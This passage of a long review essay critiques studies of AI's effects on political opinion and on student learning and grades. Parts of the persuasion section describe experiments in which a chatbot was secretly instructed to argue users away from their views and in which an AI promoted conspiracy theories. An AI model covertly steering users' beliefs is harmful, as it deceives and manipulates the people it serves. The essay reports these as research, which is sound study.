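Participants in those experiments were paid to discuss a political issue, which people rarely do with a chatbot by choice. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. A survey experiment guarantees that people receive the message, so it measures only whether they accept it.

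Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested both steps. They built their own chatbot service and had registered voters from three US states use it for four weeks. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight more weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional payments to everyone. It was supposed to do so briefly and only when the subject fit naturally.
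- For 1,106 people, the chatbot had no such instruction.
- Another 632 people also used the chatbot without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

The comparison group's chatbot ran on the same models, with the same features and general instructions, and could discuss basic income if someone brought it up. But only 0.9% of that group ever got an argument for the side the hidden instruction would have favored, compared with 44% of the group whose chatbot had the instruction.

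This design isolates the effect of the hidden instruction among people who all use AI, but it can't show how ordinary chatbots affect political views. If the underlying models already shift people toward basic income, they did so in all three groups, so comparing the groups can't reveal it.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations toward the side the chatbot argued. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with the second group, whose members chatted about autumn. If support for payments of $1,500 a month is treated as a vote, these effects are about 1 and 21 percentage points. The effect of covert argument could be anywhere from 1.6 points away from the chatbot's side to 3.7 points toward it.

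The hidden instruction had a small effect partly because the message often didn't reach people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page partway through the study. Four in ten people in the first group never saw a mention. Dividing the effect by the difference in exposure, as Cui and colleagues did for Copilot, gives 0.068 standard deviations for people who got at least one argument for the assigned side, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The passages naming basic income were also short, with a median of 54 words per covert conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

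The timing of the measurements exaggerates the contrast. People answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, while many had last seen a covert argument days or weeks earlier. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but canceled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point change lasted. If people kept 14% of it, as Hackenburg and colleagues' participants did over a longer period and on other issues, the 0.36 effect would shrink to about 0.05. The covert effect might fade too, but the tenfold difference may not last until election day.

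The 1-point shift is also toward whichever side the chatbot argued. It argued against basic income with 903 people and for it with 519. If each group moved 1 point toward the chatbot's side, average support across both groups would fall by about a quarter of a point. A company that wanted to change national policy would argue for the same side with everyone, including people who already agreed.

### Search pages with the same facts

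Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, came closer to the fixed-text control. They showed 2,004 Americans a mock search page about raw milk, fluoride in water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page for each topic always listed the same 12 results in random order, four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. The 396 people in the control group saw only these results. The others also saw an AI summary that drew on the same results but covered only the benefits or only the harms.

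On a six-point scale, summaries about benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favorable than the control group's, and summaries about harms made them 0.40 points less favorable. Each effect is about a quarter of a standard deviation. Xu and colleagues also report effects on what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but those tests combined the two kinds of summary. When they analyzed each kind separately, only the summaries about harms had a detectable effect on intentions or policy support.

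The summaries added no facts, so people must have responded to the selection of facts, their repetition or the AI label. The experiment can't separate these effects because nobody saw the same one-sided paragraph under a human editor's name. It also doesn't show that real AI summaries push people in one direction, because GPT-4o wrote these summaries under instructions to leave out half the debate. A summary that covered both sides might have had no average effect.

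A page without a summary is a cleaner control in an experiment than in ordinary search. On a real search engine, people choose their own queries, the company decides which queries get a summary, and the links change from one search to the next. Even Agarwal and Sen's extension left summaries visible on people's phones. Xu and colleagues controlled everything on the page, but their study was less realistic because participants couldn't click on the results and took a median of less than five minutes to finish.

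Some studies of slanted AI don't include a control group that gets no AI. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) gave some people AI search answers in favor of ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, and gave others answers against it. This design measures the effect of changing the slant from one side to the other. The same comparison in Xu and colleagues' data gives a gap of 0.77 points, about twice the effect of either summary compared with no summary.

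### Rival messages and secondhand beliefs

Outside an experiment, people also hear counterarguments. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI could substantially raise or lower belief, but later corrections reversed the increase. A study that ended after the first conversation would not have detected this reversal.

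Competition also changes which effect matters to a campaign. If two rival campaigns reach the same voters and their effects cancel, Hackenburg and colleagues' figures imply that a campaign gains about 6 points by replacing its canvassers with AI, but gains nothing if its rival does the same. The effects may not cancel completely, though, and two rival AI campaigns might leave voters less sure of what they think. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days compared with a non-political chat, but there was no evidence that AI could raise it.

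The campaign practices used as a baseline are also changing. In two experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But US campaigns are now experimenting with AI text messages, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). If these become routine, standard campaign practice will include AI.

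Beliefs also spread to people who never used the chatbot. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts. The chatbot had a large positive effect on these posts when it argued against a conspiracy theory, but little effect when it argued for one. So changes in belief of the same size can differ in how much they affect what other people hear.

Experiments that compare individuals miss this kind of spillover or misjudge it. Suppose a chatbot shifts the opinions of the half of the population that uses it by 4 points, and their conversations with friends shift the other half by 1 point. A randomized comparison of the two halves would show an effect of 3 points. Since half the population uses the chatbot, that implies an average shift of 1.5 points across the population, but the actual average shift is 2.5.

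### When nobody is unexposed

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up in the real world. Velez and colleagues' experiment supports this argument, but only for one method, a hidden instruction about one policy. The lack of visible effects is weaker evidence against slow change. If chatbots moved almost everyone by half a point a year, polls would show a 5-point shift after a decade, but it would be mixed with the effects of wars, recessions and elections. Comparing users with the few remaining non-users would introduce selection bias, and the non-users would still hear from friends, newspapers and politicians who relied on AI.

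Comparing issues instead of people might help, just as Anderson and colleagues compared words that AI uses especially often with their synonyms. Researchers could record which policies popular chatbots' answers favor and which they treat evenly, then check whether public opinion shifts more on the favored policies. But chatbots are trained on what people write, so their answers may favor policies that were already gaining support.

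AI companies could avoid that problem by randomizing which of two versions people get, such as one that answers a political question directly and one that lays out both sides. But this comparison would not show what people would have believed without AI, just as METR's trial of two Anthropic models did not show how people would have done without it.

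## School pupils who adopted AI compared with those who had not

Pupils usually decide for themselves whether to use a chatbot for schoolwork, so a simple comparison of users with non-users can partly reflect existing differences in ability, motivation, money or workload. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) found that in one Chinese county, pupils whose families earned 5,000 to 10,000 yuan a month were 11 percentage points more likely to have started using AI than pupils whose families earned under 200. Pupils in grades 9 and 12, who were preparing for entrance exams, were less likely to have started.

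### What a survey of 299 students can establish

*Thinking Less, Trusting More* (Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities. Between April and June 2025, each student filled in one questionnaire about how much they used and trusted AI and how they approached their coursework. In the statistical model, a student whose AI use was one standard deviation higher reported 0.66 standard deviations less reflection, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need to understand the material.

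So the heavier users in this sample described themselves as less thoughtful students. The team detected no difference in this pattern between junior and senior students, or between those with more and less experience of AI, which gives little support to the hope that students become careful users with time.

But the survey can't show that AI made anyone less thoughtful. A student who has never enjoyed puzzling over a proof has more reason to hand it to a chatbot, and would give much the same answers as a student who became less thoughtful by using one. The arrows in the model run from trust to use to thinking habits because the team's theory puts them in that order. The students were surveyed only once, so their answers can't show which came first. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they report associations, although they also write of "effects" and suggest that students may enter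 a "cognitive debt cycle".

Students who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers used AI more. The model includes these traits as predictors of AI use, but the questionnaire didn't cover grades or workload. A student taking too many courses might use AI more and reflect less because they lack time. Students also rated their own habits, so a student who reports less reflection after a year with AI may have become less reflective or may be rating themselves more honestly.

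Some of the printed numbers are also wrong. The estimate for the need to understand is −0.21, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.34, apparently because the minus signs are missing. The interval for how trust affects reflection through AI use runs from −0.54 to −0.45, which excludes the estimate of −0.39.

### Exam marks before and after pupils started

Observing the same people before and after they start using AI avoids some of these problems. Strömberg and colleagues did this with 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12, from schools that teach about 90% of the county's secondary pupils. The local education bureau supplied up to 30 months of closed-book exam results, as well as homework scores and the time between a pupil opening an assignment online and submitting it. The team rescaled all scores so that pupils who hadn't yet started using AI averaged 100.

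| Outcome | Effect once fully developed | Average effect across all adopters |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | +11% |
| Time per homework assignment | −19 minutes, from 64 to 45 | −12 minutes |
| Monthly exams | −20% | −13% |
| College entrance exam | −18% | −7% |
| High school entrance exam | −24% | −7% |

The effects on homework and monthly exams took about six months to develop fully, and the effects on entrance exams took about two years. The figures in the right-hand column are smaller because they include pupils who had only recently started using AI.

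The entrance-exam losses of 18% and 24% therefore come only from pupils who had started using AI by June 2023, when its use was still rare. Each pupil took the 2025 entrance exam once, so the apparent build-up over two years comes from comparing different pupils who started at different times. A gradual build-up makes sense, because these exams cover several years of material and a recent adopter learned most of it without AI. But early adopters already had better marks, and on the monthly exams the strongest third of pupils lost more than the weakest third (24% against 16%), so some of the build-up may reflect differences between early and late adopters.

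The date of adoption comes from a survey in late June 2025, which asked pupils when they had first used generative AI. Teachers told them to look up the registration dates in their apps, but nobody checked whether they did. Strömberg and colleagues argue that if pupils had given too late a date, their marks would have begun to fall before it, which did not happen. If pupils had given too early a date, the first months would show too small an effect, but the full effect would still be about right.

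The earliest dates are harder to explain. One group in the paper reported starting in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and ten months before the launch of Doubao, one of the county's most popular AI apps. By early 2023, these pupils' exam scores were already down by about 25%. They may have been using another homework app and counted it as generative AI. If they misremembered and weren't using AI that winter, something else must have lowered their marks.

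### How large is 1.4 standard deviations?

Monthly exam scores had a standard deviation of 14.68 points, so a fall of 20 points is about 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a fall that large takes a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 8th percentile. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes calls this extraordinarily large for education research and contrasts it with a gain of 0.31 standard deviations from AI tutoring in Nigeria. Riley (2026), in *the 50 percent problem*, puts US learning losses after the pandemic at roughly 0.25 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.13 in reading. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* found a gain of 0.27 standard deviations among students who worked in proctored sessions.

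Part of the reason is that the 1.4 refers to each pupil's average across seven to nine subjects. Good and bad results partly cancel in an average, so averages vary less than marks in one subject, and the same fall in points equals more standard deviations. In mathematics alone, scores fell by 22%, or 0.84 standard deviations, which is still a very large loss, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 20th.

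The standard deviation of 14.68 points includes scores from after AI had lowered many pupils' scores, which increased the spread. In September 2022, the standard deviation was only about 11 points among the pupils with records that far back. Using that earlier value makes the fall larger, at 1.8 standard deviations.

Averaging also reduces the spread more than one would expect. Strömberg and colleagues note that the standard deviation of the average is roughly half that of a single subject. In most schools, pupils who are good at physics also tend to be good at mathematics. If seven equally variable subjects all had correlations of 0.6 with one another, averaging them would reduce the standard deviation by only about a fifth. Cutting it in half implies correlations of about 0.1, which would mean that a pupil's physics mark barely helps to predict the mathematics mark. Monthly exams of uneven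 difficulty could produce some of this, but the entrance exams show a similar reduction, even though everyone in a grade takes the same ones apart from the choice of subjects. Strömberg and colleagues don't explain the reduction, and somebody with access to the data should investigate it before others rely on the 1.4.

### Comparing changes instead of levels

To estimate the effects, the team used a form of difference-in-differences developed by the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna for cases where people start at different times. Take the pupils who started using AI in month $g$. Their effect in a later month $t$ is their average change since the month before they started, minus the change over the same months among pupils who never started:

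$$\text{effect}(g,t) = \left(\bar{Y}^{\,g}_{t} - \bar{Y}^{\,g}_{g-1}\right) - \left(\bar{Y}^{\,\text{never}}_{t} - \bar{Y}^{\,\text{never}}_{g-1}\right)$$

Suppose pupils who started using AI in October 2024 averaged 102 in September and 83 the following March, while pupils who never started averaged 98 and then 99. The adopters' scores changed by −19 and the others' by +1, so the estimated effect is −20. Comparing the two groups only in March would give −16 instead, because the adopters began 4 points ahead. The team repeats this calculation for every starting month and averages the results.

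The subtraction removes fixed differences such as family background, but in this county there was little to remove. Before adoption, the average scores of future adopters and pupils who never adopted were within about 0.2% of each other and had moved together for ten months. On the June 2022 high school entrance exam, the two averages differed by a tenth of a point. A plain comparison of users with non-users would have given nearly the same answer, but the earlier scores were needed to know that.

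If pupils turned to AI because they were slowly falling behind, their marks would have slipped before they started using it. Similar trends before adoption are good evidence against that explanation. But the method can't separate the effect of AI from that of another change that happens at the same time. A pupil's first smartphone, for instance, may bring both chatbots and endless short videos. Demombynes also suggests that some children may have begun using AI when their parents left to work elsewhere.

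Strömberg and colleagues reply that such shocks should also hit pupils who don't use AI, and that only five of those pupils had scores that fell by more than 20% over six months. This isn't conclusive by itself, because a pupil who starts using AI in response to a shock leaves the group of non-users, and those who remain will look untroubled. The team's better argument is that hardly anyone used AI in 2022 and 2023, so most pupils who suffered a shock then would have remained non-users, yet large falls were rare in those years too. That makes it very unlikely that family troubles explain the whole drop. Demombynes agrees, but thinks the true effect could be somewhat smaller than the estimate. The argument is weaker against a change that spread through the county alongside AI, such as more time on phones.

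The results by subject make such a change harder to rule out. In June 2025, 66% of pupils reported using AI for mathematics and 55% for English, compared with 30% to 40% for each of the other subjects. Yet the largest losses were in social sciences, at 27% on average. Since about 80% of pupils used AI, no more than half of the users can have used it for politics or geography. If only those pupils' scores fell in these subjects, they must have fallen by more than 50% on average. AI may weaken study habits in general, or pupils who had used it for longer may have used it in more subjects. But other problems in pupils' lives would also lower marks in subjects for which they did not use AI.

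Pupils who reported using AI for less than an hour a week lost 5%, and those who used it for five hours or more lost 30%. One would expect this pattern if AI caused the losses, but it could also arise if pupils who had stopped studying for some other reason used AI the most.

### The shrinking group without AI

When the records begin in September 2022, almost every pupil in the county was a non-user. By June 2025, only about a fifth were, and they may have gone without AI because of a strict parent, an old phone or unusual determination. A baseline made up of pupils who haven't started using AI therefore gets smaller, and probably less typical, every month.

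Strömberg and colleagues mainly used the pupils who still hadn't adopted AI by the end as the baseline. This keeps the group's membership fixed, but it selects the group with hindsight. It leaves out most of the pupils who weren't using AI in early 2023, because they started later. Suppose the holdouts were steadier workers, and that without AI the adopters' scores would have fallen by 3 points while the holdouts' stayed level. Then 3 points of the 20-point fall would be a selection effect.

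The measured differences between the two groups are small. Girls made up 49% of the pupils who had adopted AI and 53% of those who had not, and the differences in family income and parents' jobs were also modest. The data contain no direct measure of motivation, parental supervision or access to a phone, which seem more likely to determine who adopts AI.

As a check, the team also reports estimates that add pupils who hadn't started using AI yet to the comparison group. These estimates and their standard errors match the main ones to the second decimal place. On the monthly exams, for example, both versions give a loss of 20.05 with a standard error of 0.41. Adding thousands of pupils should have changed at least the last digit, so the second calculation probably used the same comparison group as the first. If so, the effect of including these pupils is still unknown.

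The holdouts also sat in classes of 50 to 60 pupils where more and more of their classmates used AI, which could have affected the holdouts' own marks. For example, teachers might have set easier exams as the class average fell. But on county-wide exams, which gave every school the same questions, adopters' scores fell by about 23%, close to the main result. Going from no AI users in a class to a class full of them was associated with a fall of 1.1 points in holdouts' marks, though the data fit anything from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.1.

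### Why earlier adopters make poor controls

Comparing new adopters with pupils who adopted long ago gives misleading results if the effect of AI grows over time. Researchers may choose this comparison as non-users become scarce, since neither group's status changes much from then on. A standard regression that adjusts for each pupil and each month makes some of these comparisons automatically.

Suppose AI lowers scores by 5 points after one term and by 20 after two, and that nothing else changes:

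| Group | Before | After term 1 | After term 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started at the beginning of term 1 | 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Started at the beginning of term 2 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Never started | 100 | 100 | 100 |

During term 2, the later adopters lost 5 points and pupils who never started lost none, so comparing these two groups gives the correct effect of −5. But the earlier adopters lost another 15 points in the same term. If the later adopters are compared with them instead, AI appears to have raised the later adopters' scores by 10 points, because the growing damage to the earlier group counts as the normal trend.

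Strömberg and colleagues avoided this in their main estimates by never using earlier adopters as controls. Those estimates gave an average loss of 13.5%. They also ran the standard regression, which gave a smaller loss of 10.4%, as expected from the example. Both methods gave an effect of about 20% six to ten months after adoption, so the headline result doesn't depend on the choice of method.

### Pupils who kept doing their homework

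The losses were concentrated among pupils who seem to have had AI do their homework. The team counts a pupil as outsourcing homework if an assignment takes less than 50 minutes, which is faster than pupils without AI usually finished. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users were outsourcing by this definition. They got high marks for homework and very low marks in exams. AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes had about average marks before adopting AI, and their exam scores were about the same as those of non-users who took equally long.

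Some readers took this as good news about AI. Riley quotes Blake Richards, a researcher at Google, who argued that AI users do as well or better "if you control for how long students spend studying". But shorter homework is one of the ways AI could lower exam scores, so comparing only pupils with equal homework times leaves out that loss. Comparing only smokers and non-smokers with healthy lungs would leave out most of the harm of smoking in the same way. The comparison suggests that having AI needn't reduce what a pupil gets out of an hour's homework. But, as the team also points out, it can't show that making AI users who cut their homework time work longer would restore their marks, because those who kept working may have had closer supervision or known better how to study with AI.

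Strömberg told Riley that only 20 AI users ever spent 75 minutes on homework, each in a single month, so an apparent advantage for AI users at the top end of one chart is based on very few pupils. Riley overstates the problem when he writes that about half of all pupils had fully outsourced their homework. The paper's 50% refers to AI users with more than five months' experience, using a stricter limit of 45 minutes. Even if that rate applied to every AI user, it would amount to about 40% of all pupils.

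Another reader of Riley's essay wondered whether the two humps in the users' homework times meant the group contained two kinds of people. According to the paper, the second hump consists of pupils who had recently started using AI and still worked at nearly their old pace. It disappears after five months.

The drop in homework time seems too small to account for the 20% fall in exam scores. Pupils saved about 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of their total study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that practice is worth more than other kinds of study, that pupils who outsource weekend homework also outsource smaller tasks, and that missing one topic makes the next harder to learn. These explanations are reasonable, but the data can't separate them from a broader loss of interest in school.

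The team multiplies the estimated effect by the share of pupils using AI, and calculates that AI had lowered the county's average exam score by 9.9% by June 2025. Comparing whole year groups with those from before AI could test that figure without relying on anyone's memory of when they started using AI.

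## University students compared with cohorts from before ChatGPT

A university that kept its records from before November 2022 can compare today's students with earlier ones, even if almost all of today's students use AI. At one top Israeli university, all students were using AI for coursework by the 2024–25 academic year, according to surveys in *Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026). But differences between the cohorts also reflect everything else that changed in between.

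### One course over several years

The simplest design compares successive classes of a single course. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four classes of a beginners' Python course at a national university in Japan. The first class, with 39 students in early 2023, got no AI tool from the course. The three later classes, with 248 students in total, had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models. Weekly assignment scores averaged 96.5 points in the first class and 96.3, 98.2 and 98.4 in the later ones, differences that chance could easily explain. Final grades were also similar.

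This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because scores were already near the maximum. Students could resubmit an assignment until their program passed every test, and even the first class could get help from teaching assistants, classmates and websites. A student who needed a chatbot for every line could earn the same marks as one who needed no help.

The first class wasn't entirely free of AI either, since ChatGPT was already out. Ma and colleagues use that class as a baseline because its students had not yet widely adopted such tools. But in the next class, 37% said at the start of the course that they were actively using AI. If some students in the first class were also using it, that would make the two classes look more alike.

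A new exam format can affect results much more than changes in what students do. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) summarizes a study of 1,066 students who took one compulsory course over five years. From 2021 to 2024, they had a take-home exam that allowed AI, and between 2% and 6% failed each year. In 2025, the course switched to a supervised exam with the same content, grading and examiner, and 18.4% failed.

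Comparing 2021 with either 2024 or 2025 doesn't reliably show how AI affected students' knowledge. The 2025 comparison might suggest that AI had badly damaged it, and the 2024 comparison that AI had done nothing. Students may always have failed more often when they couldn't work from home, and the course had no supervised exam from before ChatGPT to check this. The researchers call the result an association and note that other things changed at the same time as the exam.

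### What else changed between cohorts

Records from a large public university in the Midwest show that many things can change at once. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined grades from fall 2016 to fall 2025 with course syllabi.

Grades were already rising by about 0.03 points a year before the pandemic, on a scale where an A is worth 4. In the courses the team analyzed, the average after ChatGPT's release was 0.14 points higher than before the pandemic. Simply comparing cohorts would attribute the whole increase to AI, although a continuation of the earlier trend could account for most or all of it.

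The pandemic changed what grades measured. Before it, unsupervised work such as essays and problem sets made up half or less of the grade in the typical student's courses. That share rose to nearly 100% in the 2020–21 academic year, fell to roughly 60% by fall 2022, and has since varied between 50% and 63%. Students from 2021 are therefore a poor baseline for unaided skill, even though none of them had ChatGPT. Students who arrived in fall 2022 had also spent part of high school in lockdown.

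Entry standards also changed, because from 2021 the university no longer required standardized test scores. New students without scores averaged 3.53 in their first term, compared with 3.68 for those with scores. If a fifth of a class has no scores, and the university would otherwise have admitted students like the other four fifths, the class average falls by 0.03 points, enough to cancel a year's rise in grades.

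Teachers also change their courses in response to AI. In *Measuring Changes in Instructor Class Design and Student Learning*, Potasznik and Haehn (2026) surveyed teachers at the University of Massachusetts Boston. Of the 15 who answered a question about this, 13 had made changes, most often by having students do more work in class. Average grades rose by 0.25 points for students of the two teachers who had changed nothing, and by 0.01 points for students of the others.

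Redesigning the courses may have prevented grade inflation. But two teachers is a very small sample, and teachers who leave their courses alone may also have become more generous graders. Only 18 of the 492 invited teachers completed the survey, so the 13 out of 15 may not be typical. Hausman and colleagues found that teachers at the Israeli university had barely adjusted.

When teachers redesign courses in response to AI, the redesign is an effect of AI, unlike the pandemic. It confounds estimates of what chatbots do to students whose courses stay the same, but it is part of AI's effect on university education as a whole.

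### Adding courses that are less open to AI

Researchers can remove changes that affect the whole university by comparing courses whose work AI can largely do with courses whose work it can't. This is difference-in-differences again, with courses in place of people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) used this method on 319 courses that ran every fall from 2018 to 2025 at a large public university in Texas. Chirikov used a language model to list the tasks required in each course's fall 2022 syllabus, which predates ChatGPT, and measured exposure to AI as the share of writing and coding tasks.

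After ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in a course consisting entirely of writing and coding tasks than in one with none, and the average grade rose by 0.12 points more. Such tasks made up 24% of the average course, so its share of A grades would be expected to rise only about 3 percentage points more than in a course without any. Across all 319 courses, the share of A grades rose from 44% in fall 2022 to 48% in fall 2025.

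The higher grades could mean that AI helped students learn, or that stronger students had moved into writing courses. To test these explanations, Chirikov adds a third difference, based on how much homework counts toward the grade. AI can write a take-home essay, but it can't easily help during a supervised exam. He argues that if students had learned more, their grades should have risen both in courses where homework counts for a lot and in courses where it counts for little.

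In courses where homework counted for relatively little, exposure to AI raised the share of A grades by 1.7 points, which could well be chance. In courses where it counted for more than the median of 30%, the rise was 17.8 points. The triple difference is the gap between these two estimates:

$$17.8 - 1.7 = 16.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

The third difference removes changes that affected all writing courses equally. If all writing teachers graded more generously after the pandemic, grades would have risen in courses with little homework too. The third difference doesn't remove changes specific to writing courses with a lot of homework, such as teachers continuing to accept late essays.

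It also doesn't fully rule out learning. If AI feedback taught students to write better essays but did nothing for their exam technique, grades would rise most in courses that grade essays written at home, which is the pattern Chirikov attributes to AI doing the work. A supervised essay at the end of such a course would help distinguish this from learning. The 16.1-point estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 6.4 points, or 8.0 when Chirikov allows for courses in the same department changing together. With the larger standard error, the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

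Chirikov also ran a placebo test, which applies the same method where there should be no effect. He replaced the share of writing and coding tasks with the share of oral presentations, which AI can't give for a student. A grades rose by an estimated 6 points, with a standard error of 9. Chirikov counts this as support for his main result because the rise isn't statistically significant. But the data fit anything from a fall of 12 points to a rise of 24, so the test can't distinguish no effect from the 13-point effect he found for writing and coding.

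Leaving out fall 2020 doesn't change the 13-point estimate, and starting the comparison in 2021 lowers it only to 11. But both baselines still include fall 2021 and fall 2022, when grading may not yet have returned to normal.

### Three universities and a disagreement about the pandemic

Hausman and colleagues compared the grades of about 36,000 students in Israel before and after ChatGPT, in two kinds of course. They call a course AI-compatible if at least 40% of the grade comes from home assignments, home exams or presentations, and AI-incompatible if these make up at most 10%. (Chirikov instead uses presentations as the task that AI can't do.) Most students took both kinds of course, so the team could compare each student's grades across courses.

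The team reports that AI raised average grades in AI-compatible courses by 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100. The lower figure comes from matching each AI-compatible course with an AI-incompatible one of similar size, type and subject. For 2023–24, the matched estimate is about 0.5, and its standard error is just as large. The gains were biggest for students near the bottom, and the chance of failing fell by about 30%.

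Zumel Dumlao and colleagues criticize this analysis because a course could change groups from year to year. Suppose a teacher whose students average 95 replaces an exam with essays in 2023. The course leaves the AI-incompatible group, which averages 84, and joins the AI-compatible group, which averages 90. The first group's average falls and the second's rises, though no student's grade has changed. Controls for individual students and course characteristics may remove only part of this selection effect. Hausman and colleagues also ran the analysis with a continuous measure of how open each course was to AI, which they kept fixed over time. The estimate for 2023–24 shrank by nearly three quarters and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

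Zumel Dumlao and colleagues fix each course's openness to AI at its 2019 value and treat 2020 to 2022 as a separate pandemic period. During those years, grades in courses that had relied on homework fell by 0.060 points relative to those in courses that had relied on supervised exams. This may be because the exam courses moved their exams online and became easier.

Nobody knows how much of that shift remained in 2023. If it had disappeared, the right baseline is the years before the pandemic, and AI raised grades by 0.010 points. If all of it remained, the right baseline is the pandemic years, and AI raised grades by 0.071. Write $\lambda$ for the share that remained. Apart from rounding, the effect of AI is:

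$$0.010 + 0.060\,\lambda$$

If half of the shift remained, for example, the effect would be 0.040 points. Only the second estimate is distinguishable from zero, so the team concludes that it has no robust evidence of an effect. The team rules out a rise of more than 0.11 points even for a course graded entirely on unsupervised work. For comparison, the step from B− to B is 0.3 points.

The three studies define exposure differently:

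| | What makes a course exposed to AI | Syllabus used | Effect on average grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chirikov | Share of tasks that are writing or coding | Fall 2022 | +0.12 on a 4-point scale |
| Hausman and colleagues | At least 40% of the grade from home assignments, home exams or presentations | Each year's own | +0.6 to +1.3 on a 100-point scale |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | Share of the grade from unsupervised work | 2019 | +0.01 to +0.07 on a 4-point scale |

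When Zumel Dumlao and colleagues put the results on a common scale, their own estimates were mostly smaller than those from the other two studies, but most of the differences could have been due to chance. The studies therefore differ less in their estimates of the effect than in their conclusions about whether it matters.

The results for A grades are harder to dismiss as small. Assuming the effects of the pandemic had passed, the share of A grades in the Midwest rose by an estimated 10.7 percentage points more in fully exposed courses, close to Chirikov's 13. Assuming they had lasted, the estimate is 3.0 points, which could be due to chance. But A grades were already becoming more common in the exposed courses well before ChatGPT, so the larger estimate probably includes some of that earlier trend.

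The Midwestern sample may also miss some of the courses where AI matters most. It relies on syllabi that teachers chose to upload, and the archive leaves out several large programs, including computer science and business. Teachers who upload syllabi may be more likely to redesign their courses, which would make the effect of AI look smaller.

### Faster homework and weaker answers under supervision

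Grades can't show whether students know less than they used to. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) examines individual mathematics problems on ALEKS, an online learning platform, using 3.2 million records from 2015 to 2025. It compares two kinds of problem within the same curriculum. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. Graph problems are harder to give to a chatbot because students must read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

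Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell 31.3% for high school students and 9.0% for middle school students, with no detectable change in grade 5. Time on graph problems stayed stable, so a general loss of patience or a platform-wide change is unlikely to explain the drop.

The team also checked whether students had become more efficient at word problems, perhaps because chatbots had taught them good methods. They used 12.2 million response times from a separate ALEKS test that places new students in college mathematics courses. Some students take it under supervision and others at home. The time spent on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems at home but didn't fall under supervision, as one would expect if the time saved at home came from using AI during the test.

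The placement test also shows whether students answered correctly. Rismanchian and colleagues used the questions that the platform assigns at random, because it picks the others to suit each student's level. Relative to graph problems, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% under supervision and rose by 85% at home.

A 25% fall in the odds of a correct answer is smaller than a 25% fall in correct answers. If students used to answer 60% of word problems correctly, the odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5. Cutting the odds by a quarter gives 1.125, or about 53% correct. Raising them by 85% gives 2.775, or about 74% correct. In this example, the share of correct answers on the same kind of question would fall by 7 percentage points in the university's testing center and rise by 14 at home.

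The team argues that hardly anything except AI could produce both changes. AI is by far the most likely reason for the rise at home, but the fall under supervision could have a separate cause. If pandemic schooling left students worse at reading, they would do worse on word problems under supervision but could make up for it at home with a chatbot. Results would then rise at home and fall under supervision even if AI had not affected anyone's skill.

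The data on correct answers start in the third quarter of 2020, so the whole baseline for the loss of skill comes from the pandemic. The data on study time go back to 2015 and don't have this problem. The estimated loss of skill also rests on only 6,698 supervised answers, which are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 2% to 44% in the odds of a correct answer. Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't observe AI use, and the students whose study time they measured weren't the ones who took the placement test. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

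Even so, the study comes closer to measuring skill than the grade studies do, because it uses a supervised test given both before and after ChatGPT's release. Its results agree with the randomized experiments in which people who practiced fractions with a chatbot later did worse without it.

### How grades can rise while skill falls

A course grade combines work that AI can help with and work that it can't. Suppose homework counts for 60% of the grade and a supervised exam for 40%. AI raises homework scores from 80 to 92, but students practice less, and their exam scores fall from 70 to 60:

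| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Homework (60%) | 80 | 92 |
| Supervised exam (40%) | 70 | 60 |
| Course grade | 76 | 79.2 |

The grade rises by about 3 points while unaided performance falls by 10. With these scores, the grade rises in any course where homework counts for more than about 45% and falls where it counts for less. So two universities with identical students could report opposite trends just because they weight homework differently.

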